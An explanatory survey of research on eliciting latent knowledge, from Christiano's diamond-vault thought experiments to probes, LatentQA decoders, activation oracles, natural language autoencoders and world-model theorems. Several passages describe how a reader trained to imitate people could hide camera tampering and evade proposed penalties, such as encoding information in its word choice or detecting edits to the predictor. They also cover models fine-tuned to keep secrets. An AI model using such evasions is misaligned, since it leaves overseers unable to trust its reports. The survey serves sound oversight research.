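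One drawback is that E can now do better by ignoring F and recomputing everything with a program built for speed. Christiano and colleagues found another, using the example of a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will steal it is still undecided. A reader that stops at the first sign that the diamond is safe, or that people will think so, saves computation but gives the wrong answer if the theft happens.

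Christiano's next fix replaces E with a circuit C(X) that outputs a complete set of beliefs. These beliefs must be consistent even where people don't know the answers, and the beliefs about Y must match F's prediction. The developers then look for a good balance between the circuit's size and its usefulness. The honest circuit follows F's computation and translates its state into words.

To test this, Christiano imagined that F's predicted world contains a slip of paper with reasonable but unreliable beliefs written on it, which C could copy. If the prediction of Y does not depend on the slip, the smallest circuit need not include the slip, because C could do the computation behind the writing directly.

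If the prediction depends on the slip, C has to account for the slip's effects. Suppose the slip reads "The diamond is safe and the guard will stay all night". The guard reads it, decides that a safe diamond needs no guard, and goes home, so F predicts a video of an empty guardroom. A circuit that copies the slip would contain contradictory claims, that the guard stays and that the guardroom is empty, and would fail the consistency check. If the slip instead gave the correct Y, C could again leave out the slip and run the writer's computation.

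Christiano thought there was a pretty good chance of finding a contradiction in such cases, but the chance depends on what is written on the slip. If the slip reads only "The diamond is safe", the guard still goes home and the copied belief doesn't contradict anything in the video.

### Matching the two models node by node

Christiano's third repair gives each variable in the human's model its own translation and adds a penalty for explaining why the translations fit together. It assumes that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets.

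For each human variable v, a correspondence specifies a set N(v) of the predictor's variables and a function f_v that calculates v from them. Observations such as the video have to correspond to themselves. Each v also needs an explanation, which is a set of the predictor's variables that includes N(v) and the sets for all of v's direct causes. To test an explanation, the developers run only that part of the predictor's model:

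1. Give a random value to any variable whose own causes are missing from the set.
2. Sample the other variables with the predictor's probabilities.
3. Use the functions to translate the results into the human's variables.
4. Check that v depends on its causes with exactly the probabilities in the human's model.

The search chooses the correspondence that requires the least total computation to sample every explanation and evaluate every f_v.

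In a small invented example, the predictor has three variables: e, whether the pedestal is empty; s, whether the picture comes from the camera or from a recording; and o, the picture. The human also has three: D, whether the diamond is there; H, whether someone has hacked the camera; and O, the picture. The pedestal is empty 10% of the time. Independently of that, the recording plays 20% of the time, and it always shows the diamond. The human's probabilities match these. Sampling e or s takes 1 unit of computation, and rendering o takes 100.

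The honest correspondence reads D from e and H from s. Explaining D requires only e, and explaining H requires only s, but explaining O requires all three variables.

The imitating correspondence takes the picture as input and samples D and H together, with the probabilities a person would assign after seeing it. The picture shows a diamond 92% of the time, and a person who sees one is 98% confident (0.90/0.92) that it is really there. The overall probabilities are correct, so the correspondence passes the check. But all its explanations need the picture along with e and s, because a picture chosen at random would show a diamond half the time instead of 92%. Suppose the inference takes 10 units for each of D and H.

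A third candidate becomes possible if a guard checks the pedestal and writes down whether the diamond is there. Predicting the guard's note takes 50 units. The explanations of D and O now have to include the note and everything that produced it.

| Correspondence | Explain D | Explain H | Explain O | Evaluate functions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read e and s | 1 | 1 | 102 | 2 | 106 |
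| Infer D and H from the picture | 102 | 102 | 102 | 20 | 326 |
| Read the guard's note and s | 51 | 1 | 152 | 2 | 206 |

The honest correspondence requires the least computation. The choice of reader matters when the pedestal is empty and the recording plays, because the honest reader reports that the diamond is gone, while the imitating reader gives a 98% probability that it is there. Inferring hidden facts from the picture is the failure described in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. It was attractive there because it might take few bits to describe, but this method penalizes only computation. Replacing F with a faster simulation would not help either, because O still has to correspond to the predictor's own picture, and explaining that correspondence would require F's computation as well as the substitute's.

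The method requires an exact match, so the honest correspondence would fail if the predictor put the chance of a recording at 21% instead of 20%, and real human models are far less accurate than that. Filling in missing causes with random values also ignores correlations between them. But if an explanation could assume any correlation, it could assume that the guard is always right without showing why.

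Overlap between explanations is another difficulty. Here e and s count twice against the honest correspondence, and in a large model the same variables might count against it thousands of times, which could favour another correspondence with less overlap. But if reusing a variable added nothing to the count, a single simulated guard could supply notes on every question and be counted only once. Christiano became much more optimistic as he worked on this idea, but still thought something like it was more likely to fail than to work.

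Christiano and colleagues later described a looser version, which examines why a reader is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. An honest reader might meet this expectation because F has a neuron for each of these two facts and a strong connection between the neurons. An imitating reader meets it because it searches for a consistent story about the video. Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about this approach than any other, but could not yet define a "reason".

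### Other penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposal by looking for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A counterexample shows that a penalty cannot guarantee honesty, but the penalty might still help in practice. The Alignment Research Center used the same approach in early 2022 when it offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that overcame the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to those 32.

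Several penalties compare a reader's answers across different situations. One targets a correlation that imitation creates. Suppose that, under some condition, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe and a 1% chance to the diamond really being safe, while people assign 1% to each. The diamond looks safe about half the time, and a reader that imitates people divides those cases evenly between the two explanations. It reports tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but hardly ever both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide 6% of the time. The honest reader's answers show no such correlation, so developers could penalise readers whose answers do.

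An imitating reader can avoid this penalty by finding the suspicious correlations and adjusting its answers to hide them. To do so, it has to identify where people's predictions are wrong. That could take a lot of computation if it had to run F repeatedly, but a model only twice as complex as the human's might reveal the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Sam Marks proposed penalizing a reader whose answers change suddenly between similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond, taking one second in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video doesn't show it going up. An honest reader's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while an imitating reader switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty requires a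 measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between F's activations. But if F stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" changes the activations only slightly while describing a very different situation, so the honest reader's answers would also change suddenly.

Another penalty applies to readers that work with many different predictors. An honest reader avoids this penalty because it depends on the details of F's representation and outputs nonsense with another predictor. An imitating reader needs only the predicted video, so it works with other predictors too. But it could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to F and outputting nonsense otherwise. This requires storing a description of F, which is short if F is a huge simulation that follows a few simple laws.

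Other proposals limit which activations the reader can use. An honest reader might need only the few that represent the diamond, while an imitating reader would need the whole video. If the reader chooses the activations, the robber who tampers first is again a counterexample, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true. If the developers fix the choice in advance, the honest reader may fail because F stores the same fact in different places on different inputs. Choosing activations at random and training many readers fails if every selection large enough for honest translation is also large enough for imitation.

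Developers could also compress F's state until it contains enough information to answer a set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. The best compression may store the answers a person would give, because it can discard everything in F's state that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a model could find such a compression with a reasonable amount of computation, and expected that in practice the best one would combine translation and imitation.

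The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reader when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess F's activations. Honest answers carry information about F's state that the video does not, but the reader can also encode that information in its choice of words. Limiting it to a few fixed answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder. The reader can still encode information in its answers about facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether someone tampered with the camera is the most important question, and it may also be one whose answer the reader can use this way.

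Abram Demski proposed using the reader to edit the predictor, F. The developers make the smallest change to F's state that changes the reader's answer to one question, rerun the later part of F's computation, and ask people whether the reader's other answers are now plausible. However, an imitating reader could check one part of F's state for signs of editing. If it found any, it would decode the edit as a description of the imagined change and answer as a person would if told about that change. The smallest edit would then be the one that writes this description into that part of F's state.

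It might also help to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalise how much the reader changes from one to the next. For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and small updates might then keep the reader honest. But a predictor can acquire a completely new way of modelling the world, such as tracking individual cells as well as whole objects. The reader would need a large addition to translate this honestly, even while it had little influence on the predictions. Imitating people's answers for that part could be simpler, in which case the reader would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

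Christiano and colleagues also considered combining the two kinds of constraint. In the case of the robber who tampers first, the fastest reader may contain an honest translation together with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. Under imitative generalisation, people would learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces of knowledge while trying to score as well as possible on the penalised task. They could then discard the shortcuts and answer with the translation. This works only if the search finds those pieces in a form people can use, with about as much compute as ordinary training.

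If they had to deal with a powerful model at short notice, they would train many readers with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as unsafe if any reader reported tampering. A reader that does well in training and then fails is most likely imitating people, so it will miss tampering rather than falsely report it. Even a single warning therefore deserves attention, provided nobody has trained the readers to give alarming answers or to disagree for its own sake. The method still depends on at least one reader detecting the tampering.

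## Direct extraction from language models: probes and trained decoders

Researchers have built readers for real language models, mostly without the constraints that Christiano and colleagues considered. They usually fit a reader to example answers, without penalizing computation or having anyone judge the translation. The source of those answers largely determines whether the reader could have learned to imitate its labellers.

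### Asking the model

A developer who wants to know what a model believes can start by asking it, which requires no access to its activations. Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability predicted its decisions almost as well as a belief inferred from many other answers.

Asking works less well when a model is reluctant to answer. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what Llama models infer about their users. They asked the models either an open question, such as "What gender do you think I am?", or the same question with a list of options. Llama-3.1-8B often answered well, especially when given options, but tended to do worse on gender than on other attributes.

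Llama-3.1-70B did much worse than the smaller model at identifying users' gender in PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose users had described themselves in a survey. It was right 26% of the time on the open question and 6% when given options. Guessing "male" or "female" at random would have scored higher, so the model was probably avoiding the question rather than lacking a belief about the user's gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models directly may become less reliable as they become more capable, though two models are little evidence for a trend.

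### When answers and probes disagree

Early studies found that probes answered factual questions slightly better than the models they were attached to, and some researchers concluded that models know the right answer but output a different one. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Cognitive Dissonance* using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards. They compared zero-shot answering, which they call querying, with a linear probe. The questions were yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and factual claims to judge true or false (CREAK). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

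| Questions and model | Query | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Hidden knowledge would show up as many cases where the probe was confidently right and the query was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, either the probe or the query was unsure. The probes were also better calibrated than the queries, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often they were right.

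The last column uses a weighted average of the two probabilities, λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(query), with λ chosen on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe in four of the six cases, so the model's output contained some information that the probe missed.

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. They used one prompt format per experiment and thought a better one probably existed, especially for CREAK, where the queries did no better than chance. So when a probe outperforms a model queried without fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that the model is withholding something.

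### Fitting a linear probe

If asking is not enough and the question is fixed in advance, a supervised linear probe is the next thing to try. It takes four steps:

1. Collect texts with a label for the question. In the experiments above, each text was a question followed by an answer, and the label said whether the answer was correct.
2. Run the model on each text and save its activation h at one layer and one token, a token being a word or part of a word.
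3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones.
4. Test the probe on new texts. To answer a yes-no question, compute p for both answers and divide each by their sum. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, the probability of "yes" is 0.75.

Liu and colleagues used the last token in the last layer and found that other layers made little difference. Choi and colleagues used the middle layer. They took the five tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, because a probe needs a fixed-size input and users' messages vary in length. These tokens give the probe much less information than the whole message contains.

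The main argument for a linear probe is its limited capacity. An activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on one token has 4,097 parameters. That is far too few to simulate a labeller, although the probe can still copy a labeller's answer if the model has already computed it. A probe's success shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present.

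*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used such probes to study how a chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, represents its user. The probes were trained on 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations for each of four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each category, such as "adolescent", had a separate probe on the model's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, reported similar linear directions in several other open chatbots.

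These probes are trained on the category that the conversation is supposed to show, which may differ from the one the model has inferred. With the PRISM conversations, Choi and colleagues could train one probe on users' real gender and another on the gender that the model's behaviour implied. A probe trained on real gender learns whatever best predicts it, including clues that the model ignores when it responds. The same applies to questions about the world, where a probe trained on people's labels learns what people think.

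A probe also needs new labels and new training for every question. Probes that Choi and colleagues trained on one dataset often transferred poorly to conversations in a different format.

### LatentQA: using a copy of the model as the reader

A language model can replace the probe if a developer wants to ask open questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained such a reader, which they call a decoder. One of their examples shows how it works:

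1. Give the target model an instruction followed by a user's message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"
2. Record the target's activations at layer 15 while it processes the message.
3. Make a copy of the target to serve as the decoder. Give the copy a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question "How will the assistant speak?", and replace the placeholders' activations at layer 0 with the recorded ones. This replacement is called patching.
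4. Fine-tune the copy to give the answer "Like a pirate".

The researchers tested many pairs of layers before choosing these. The middle of the target should contain the richest representations of meaning, and patching at the start of the decoder leaves it the most layers to process them. In some training examples, the decoder receives activations from the user's message but not from the instruction, because otherwise it could simply recover the instruction's words. The message's activations still contain traces of the instruction, since the target processes each token using the earlier ones.

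On questions such as which sport an athlete plays, the decoder was 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes and 38.2 points more accurate than methods that patch activations into an untrained copy. Given only the user's message, it also identified hidden instructions 10.8 points more often than GPT-4 did with both the message and the reply. In one case, the target model played Claude Shannon and mentioned a codebreaker. Its words fitted Alan Turing equally well, but when asked about the character's most famous discovery, the decoder answered information theory.

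The 16,732 training items covered goals, personas and facts given in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the answers, as well as the instructions, messages and replies. The answers therefore describe what o1-preview took an instruction to imply, and nobody compared them with the target's own state. A decoder could learn to imitate the labeller by recovering the instruction from the activations and answering as o1-preview would.

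### Getting the answers from the model's behaviour

Choi and colleagues kept this type of decoder but took their training answers from the target model's "revealed beliefs", meaning the assumptions its behaviour implies. For example, if a model tells someone to renew a driving licence in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the person lives in Japan.

Their training set covers 80 attributes of users. In each example, a system prompt (background instructions to the model) hints at one value of an attribute, and the user asks a question whose answer depends on that value. The target model answered each question twice. GPT-4.1-mini judged which value each answer assumed, with the options in up to ten different orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They kept an example only if the most probable value was the intended one and the hint made it more probable. For Llama-3.1-8B,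 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, checked these again and wrote the questions and answers for the decoder. The decoder received activations only from the user's question.

Labels based on behaviour are better evidence of the target's beliefs than labels based on instructions. But the filter discards every example in which the target's belief differed from what the prompt's author intended, so a decoder that reports the author's intention fits the training data as well as one that reports the target's belief. Christiano's trusted questions have the same limitation.

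The gender test on PRISM separates the model's belief from the user's real gender slightly better, because the researchers also kept conversations in which the 8B model had the gender wrong. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases and the user's real gender in 61%, while the model's own answer when asked matched the real gender in 56%. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a probe trained on users' real gender. The decoder therefore follows the model's assumption more closely than the facts, although another reader with the same stereotypes might make the same mistakes from the text.

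Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. The researchers adjusted the target's activations until the decoder's answer changed, then checked whether the target's behaviour had changed too. The behaviour usually changed when the decoder received activations from every layer, but much less often when it received them only from layer 15, even though both decoders answered about equally well. A decoder can therefore answer accurately without having found the information that drives the target's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened small groups of neurons associated with France, India or South Korea, both decoders' answers followed the target's behaviour fairly closely.

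### Following a question about a user's occupation

One of their test sets asks about occupation, with 62 possible values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini wrote messages in which a person implies an occupation without naming it. Suppose a user writes, "I've spent all week brushing soil off broken pots, and my knees are killing me", then asks for a realistic Wikipedia biography box. The question passes through these steps:

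1. To find the target's belief, the researchers begin the biography box for it, stop just after "occupation =", and let it finish ten times. GPT-4.1-mini assigns each result to an occupation. If "archaeologist" comes first and is the intended answer, the example stays in the test.
2. They run the target on the message and record its activations at every layer.
3. They give the decoder one placeholder for each recorded token, patch in the activations at the same layers, and ask what the model believes the user's occupation is, with lettered options.
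4. They begin the decoder's reply with "The answer is" and read off its probability for each letter. They average over several wordings and orders of the options, and the occupation with the highest probability is the decoder's answer.

The decoder's training covered industries but not occupations. On occupation, country and religion combined, it did worse than asking the target model an open question. A decoder trained on the original LatentQA data was almost perfect on this test set, so narrow training on users' attributes was not an advantage here. A linear probe would have had little training data, since 1,000 messages for 62 occupations is only about 16 per occupation before filtering.

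Most people who saw the message would also say "archaeologist", so the correct answer does not show whose view the decoder reports. A case where the target wrote "gardener" would be more informative, but the filter removes such cases.

### Activation Oracles: training on many kinds of question

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer questions unlike those in their training. They added each recorded activation v to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder, just after the second layer:

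h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. The decoder can therefore accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate scaling.

The roughly one million training examples have answers from three sources:

- The LatentQA questions about hidden instructions have answers from OpenAI's model.
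- Seven classification datasets supply yes-no labels, for instance on whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Ordinary text supplies the rest. The oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

An oracle trained on the second source could learn to say what annotators consider true. The third source needs no labeller, so it can grow with the available text. But people wrote much of that text, so learning to predict it rewards the oracle for saying what a person would say next, whether or not it is true.

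Three of the four main tests used models fine-tuned in an earlier study to keep a secret. The oracle was trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning. In one test, copies of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The best method without activations was to write the start of a user's turn, such as "The secret is", and let the model continue it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

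In a harder test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures may understate how well the method works, because the fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-no questions about the same facts. Broader training generally helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

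Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess and do not express uncertainty. They also found that simply prompting the model detected invented facts well in ordinary use, where a decoder may not be worth the extra effort.

### Better questions for the oracles

Many LatentQA questions may ask for information that the activations do not contain, which would train an oracle to guess or answer vaguely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with questions about the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a written chain of reasoning in two and asked a question about the second part. The answer would be hard to guess from the first part's text, but the first part's activations might reveal it. The oracle then answered from those activations.

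The answers thus come from what the target went on to write. They are closer to the target's own view than another model's reading of an instruction, but they leave out anything the target never writes. If a predictor knew about the blackmail but always wrote that Alice was running errands, none of the training questions made from its text would have the right answer.

On the researchers' own tests, where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. With activations from five neighbouring layers, text written by the target model, and stronger patching, it reached 0.435. But Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and think the oracles have mainly become easier to use. The oracles still often invent details, although keeping only answers that recur across repeated samples removes many of these.

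Two of their practical findings affect how developers should judge an oracle. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to everything, so one of them scored 50% on detecting flattery. But it still gave "Yes" a higher probability for a random positive case than for a random negative one 83% of the time. An oracle's score also depends on how many tokens' activations it is given. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The target model scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

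Further training on narrow tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes, so for a fixed question with good labels, a probe is still the better choice. Oracles are more useful for open questions, but only when the model's written reasoning does not already contain the answer.

### Predictive Concept Decoders: a limit on what the reader sees

A decoder that receives complete activations gives no indication of what its answer depends on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put an encoder between the target and the decoder. For each token's activation a, it computes

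a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ measures how strongly the activation expresses each of 32,768 concepts learned during training. TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the others to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into an activation for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts have to be useful for many questions.

In the first stage of training, the target processes 32 tokens of web text, and the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16. The decoder predicts the next 16 tokens, and the researchers use its errors to train both the encoder and the decoder. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder on the revealed beliefs about users described above, mixed with more web text. Because the encoder is frozen, the labels can affect how the decoder interprets the concepts but not which concepts it receives.

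The subject model was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers left questions about gender and age out of the second stage. Once the first stage had used 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well on these questions as one given complete activations. It did poorly when paired with an encoder trained separately to reconstruct activations. Huang and colleagues also report that the decoder revealed a model's use of secret hints when direct questions did not, although the limit on concepts reduced performance on some complex tasks.

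Developers can inspect the concepts behind the decoder's answer. When the target refused a harmful request, its explanation was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which supports the decoder's answer but doesn't prove it. The concepts can also be hard to interpret. For example, those relevant to a male user included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

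The encoder is a practical version of the proposal to compress the predictor's state, so its concepts may likewise record what a person would say instead of what the predictor believes.

### Decoders that learn without labelled answers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions from the main training. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

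‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a small error.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each activation. After this, the two parts together explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier wording helps keep the explanations readable.

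For the occupation question, a developer would look for the user's job in the explanation instead of asking for it. The researchers found that explanations mention occupations that a model can infer from context. The explanations also helped them find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

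Another test checked whether the model used what an explanation described. While the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Explanations also contain false details, though these usually fit the theme of the text. For example, if the text mentions a dynasty, an explanation might name a king from that dynasty whom the text does not mention.

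Training on reconstruction does not reward repeating a labeller's mistakes, but it does not require honest explanations either. The reconstructor is a copy of part of the target, so it may be able to repeat the target's inferences. If an explanation listed the clues about Alice but never mentioned blackmail, the reconstructor might still recover an activation that represents blackmail.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A closely related method by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), provides some evidence for this. The method's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes classified the same activations better.

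Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. One cause may be that the reconstructor outputs a single activation. For example, one explanation might fit activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both explanations score the same in training. Chen instead models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. In three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

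*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the extra supervision to the target so that its activations are easier to decode, and measures any resulting loss in how well the target predicts text. Christiano had also expected that it would be hard to fit a reader to a predictor that had already finished training.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a separate, frozen model to answer questions about the reconstruction. Developers can inspect the reconstruction, and the method recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. However, the first model is trained to stay close to the source text, and the second isn't given the activation. If the source text shows only a woman running errands, an accurate reconstruction leads the second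 model to the labellers' answer.

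## What can be proved about learning an honest reader

None of these readers has been proved honest. A proof would have to show that a compact honest reader exists for the predictor, that it scores better on the training objective than the imitating answerer, and that gradient descent can find it with a feasible amount of data and computation. Any one of these can hold without the others. For example, a compact honest reader may exist but score worse than the imitating answerer, and even if it scores better, gradient descent may fail to find it.

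### What a capable agent must have learned

The closest result on existence is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper also gives a procedure that recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can reach any state from any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Its goal is either a sequence of sub-goals ("find the engineer, then alert them") or a choice among several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ)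 times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

From the choices of such an agent, anyone can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error at depth 51 is still at most 0.14.

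The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 35% of the time, and the agent's goal is either to press button A and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pulls, or to press button B and then have it open more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The door opens at most six times with probability 42% and at most seven times with probability 60%. A perfect agent therefore presses B when k is 6 and A when k is 7, and this switch shows that the lever works about a third of the time. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which moves the switch a little. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

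The guarantee is weak for rare events. With a perfect agent and depth 51, the permitted error for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the competence condition without having learned how often such an event happens, and tampering with a camera may be such an event.

The agent must also be competent over several steps. A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action, its choices provide no information about the transition probabilities.

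Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the bound did not guarantee that the recovered model would be accurate. The model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model in simple environments.

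Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. First, the agent may choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between A and B always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Second, the agent no longer has to see the state. Even if all states look the same to it, a near-optimal agent must contain the probabilities of moving between them.

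This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Nobody yet knows which parts of that world could be recovered from such an agent. A video predictor is in a similar position, because its training objective refers only to what the camera shows.

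### From a world model to an answer

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help people oversee agents that know more than they do. The procedure has an advantage over probes because it needs neither labels nor access to activations. With a trained probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

A recovered world model is still far from an honest reader, because developers have to name a transition's states in the goal before they can ask about it. For the vault, they would already have to know which of the predictor's states count as "the diamond is inside", but an honest reader is supposed to supply that translation. The theorem assumes that developers already have it. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, it described learning how to map between an AI's model of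 the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The procedure also recovers general rules instead of beliefs about the case at hand. It can show how likely a blackmailer is to act once a threat has arrived, but the question about Alice is whether a threat has arrived. In the original theorem the agent sees the current state, and in the version by Cifuentes the procedure recovers the transition probabilities but not the agent's estimate of which state it is in.

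The recovered probabilities approximate the true ones, whereas honesty concerns what the model believes. Richens and colleagues have a variant that addresses this, in which the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model, mistakes included, if the agent is nearly optimal by that model's standards. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what the agent "knows" in a deeper sense.

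Finally, the theorem gives no upper bound on the size of a reader. The procedure queries the agent from outside, one transition at a time, and the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states. Nobody has proved that a component attached to the activations could translate using few bits or little time. In the Game of Life example, translation takes more resources as the predictor grows, and if the human model consists of simulated neurons, there may be no short description of what words mean.

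### Causal influence diagrams

Even if a compact honest reader exists, the training objective has to favor it. Friedl and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what directly affects what. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables give the reward in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the variable is observable to the agent when it makes that decision. All other variables are latent at that moment.

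The developers have observable and latent variables of their own. The weather reporter described earlier might receive questions about sunshine, which neither it nor the developers measure. Sunshine affects the temperature reading, so the reporter can make a good guess. But the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't check the guess.

In this framework a training strategy has three parts:

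- a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe
- a procedure for collecting data from a set S of training distributions, which are the situations available for training
- an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.

An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations S if it follows the reward-maximizing policy in every situation in S. Its answer to a question is honest if it names the value to which its own causal model gives the highest probability.

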